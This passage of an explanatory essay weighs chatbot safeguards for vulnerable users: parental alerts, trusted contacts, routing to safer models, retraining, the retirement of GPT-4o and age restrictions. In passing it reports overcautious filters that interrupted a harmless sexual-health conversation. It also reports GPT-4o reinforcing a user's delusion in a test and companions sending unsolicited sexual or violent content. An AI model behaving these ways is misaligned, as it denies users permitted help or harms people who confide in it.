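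A strict daily limit can also cut off a user in crisis. A 15-year-old who starts talking about suicide one minute before her limit needs an exception, but other teenagers may quickly learn what to type to get one.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

If a parent links their account to their child's, OpenAI can warn the parent when ChatGPT detects signs that the child may be in danger. A small team of trained reviewers first decides whether to send the alert, and the parent doesn't see the conversation.

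The two groups that tested ChatGPT's parent alerts got different results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts reached the parent accounts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total, but that figure is easy to misread, because a parent needs one good warning, not one for every prompt. The lack of alerts on new accounts is more worrying.

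OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to the same article. OpenAI's objection applies less to CCDH's test, because its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts. According to Brinsa, OpenAI alerted the British and Irish parents within 15 minutes of testers first raising suicide or self-harm, but sent nothing to the American and Canadian parents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats CCDH's statement that the chatbot failed to notify parents in "almost all cases". That is true of the conversations, which produced only three alerts in total, but two of the four parents did receive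 an alert.

Alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports "encouraging engagement" with parental controls but gives no number there. A child whose parents are violent, or would be furious to learn that he is gay, has good reason to fear an alert. If that fear stops him from confiding in the chatbot and he has nobody else to talk to, the safeguard leaves him more alone.

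OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature for adults that alerts a person the user has chosen. This avoids much of the privacy problem but depends on the user choosing someone in advance. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, might not have chosen anyone.

### Routing to a safer model

Some services use a classifier to spot sensitive messages and send them to a more careful model. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* lists this among the changes OpenAI made in October 2025, alongside retraining and prompts to take breaks. OpenAI introduced these changes together, so the improvement in replies doesn't measure how much routing contributed. Models differ so much in tests that switching to a better one should often help, if the classifier notices the problem.

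Users may notice the switch too. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. One described how ChatGPT's tone changed and a blue badge appeared after a message triggered its safety system. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said, and compared it to a punishment. Another said that filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. A third preferred Gemini's fixed disclaimers, which did not change the tone of the conversation.

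These users may be a large share of the people routing affects. In the earlier example, about seven in eight alerts from a fairly good classifier were false, so most of the people it rerouted would not be in crisis.

Participants also described how companies responded to complaints. The person who disliked the blue badge had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for over a month. Another said a Replika moderator had suggested that they had probably tried to get around the app's rules. Two said Nomi's developers blamed or confronted people who reported problems. One participant said that some services refused a request four times and then fulfilled it on the fifth, which made him doubt that the companies were serious about their restrictions.

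Eom and colleagues relied on self-reports from members of Reddit communities about AI companions, so they heard mainly from people who still used the apps. Someone who had deleted an app after a breakdown might want far stricter controls. But the participants were not simply opposed to safeguards. Several had received unsolicited sexual or violent content, and one supported intervention over suicide while objecting to restrictions that would "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

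### Retraining

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can help people no classifier would have flagged. It also has the strongest evidence that it improves replies. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved every measure of mental-health replies the company published, but by very different amounts.

| Measure of mental-health replies | Comparison | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| A test made up of difficult conversations | August's GPT-5 with October's | 90% |
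| OpenAI's estimate for real conversations | GPT-5 before and after the update | 65% |
| Clinicians' judgement of difficult conversations | GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 | 39% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The other two are from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The clinicians' figure is surprisingly low. OpenAI had already said that August's GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer bad replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. If October's update then removed 65% of the remaining bad replies, the total fall since GPT-4o should have been about 74%. The figures need not match exactly, because the conversations and definitions differed, but the size of the improvement depends on who judges the replies and which ones they see.

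In 2026 OpenAI added short summaries of safety-related context that the model can use when it replies. These might help a chatbot connect a lost job with an ambiguous sentence in a story, as in the Captain Ilse example. The company reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the downside for them seems small. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a false note about someone's state of mind could affect later replies.

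These figures don't measure how many people were hurt. A better reply presumably helps some users, but people can ignore good advice or read a terrible reply without being harmed. To show that fewer people were hurt, OpenAI would need to know what happened to users after the conversation.

### When a safety change takes away a companion

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in early 2023 is one of the few safety changes for which users' own experiences provide some evidence of both benefit and harm. Complaints of sexual harassment in its app reviews fell sharply afterwards, but other users felt they had lost a partner. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites earlier research in which users described "genuine grief" and serious mental-health crises after companies removed affectionate features or put them behind a paywall.

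This kind of loss is confusing because the companion is still there. After an update, it may have the same name and face and still have the user's birthday on record, but reply like a stranger. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) relates this to ambiguous loss, grief over someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone.

Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. One said it was like having a companion "ripped out of my arms". Another, who admitted to being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, found that GPT-5 had "no compassion". Safety was probably not the only reason for the change. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o partly to simplify its products, and one participant suspected that the company was cutting costs and presenting it as concern for users.

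Users' grief over losing GPT-4o is a real harm, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI should have kept the model, because GPT-4o could also reinforce a delusion, as it did in the test with "Lee". OpenAI restored it for paying users, which gave some people back a source of comfort but left others exposed to the same risk.

Companies can make such changes less abrupt. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion remembers, take their data with them, and get emotional as well as technical support when they leave. Character.AI's ban followed some of this approach, with four weeks' notice, a falling time limit and continued access to old chats, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-4o overnight. Nobody seems to have compared how users coped with the two changes, but giving notice has little downside unless the old version is so dangerous that four more weeks of it would do more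 harm than a sudden ending.

### Should companies keep minors out?

Koh (2026) argues in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, published in Singapore's Straits Times, that a teen version is not enough and that governments should require age checks. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version. Those who want minors barred can point out that parents cannot see what a chatbot writes and that several promised protections failed when tested.

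By contrast, Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls blanket bans and age verification ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. Ambrose, who writes for the think tank ITIF, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. The teenagers' Reddit posts give this view some support because they describe comfort and practice for difficult conversations as well as dependence. However, parental alerts were among the safeguards that did badly in the 2026 tests, so this approach relies on controls that don't yet work well.

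Whether to ban chatbots for minors could reasonably depend on the product. In tests by Liao and colleagues, the Character.AI characters did far worse than the safest general assistants, so the case for banning open-ended roleplay for minors is much stronger than the case for banning every chatbot. Banning all chatbots would also take away homework help, and might send some children to smaller services without any checks.

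Adults who use companions disagree about age limits. One interviewee supported them because children can't recognise when a conversation is becoming inappropriate, but another, who worked with teenagers, thought teenagers would always get round the checks. A third accepted age limits but objected to giving a name and birth date to an outside verification company. Several interviewees resented the assumption that they were ill and needed rescuing.

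Deng and colleagues would add protection based on vulnerability as well as age. In their study, the timing and duration of risky content varied more for vulnerable users than for healthy ones, so a fixed rule would often act too early or too late for them. They recommend safeguards that respond to changes in a user's mood and behaviour. These could protect a newly divorced adult whom an age check would let through. But finding him would require monitoring everyone's feelings, which would give adults who already feel watched more reason to object.
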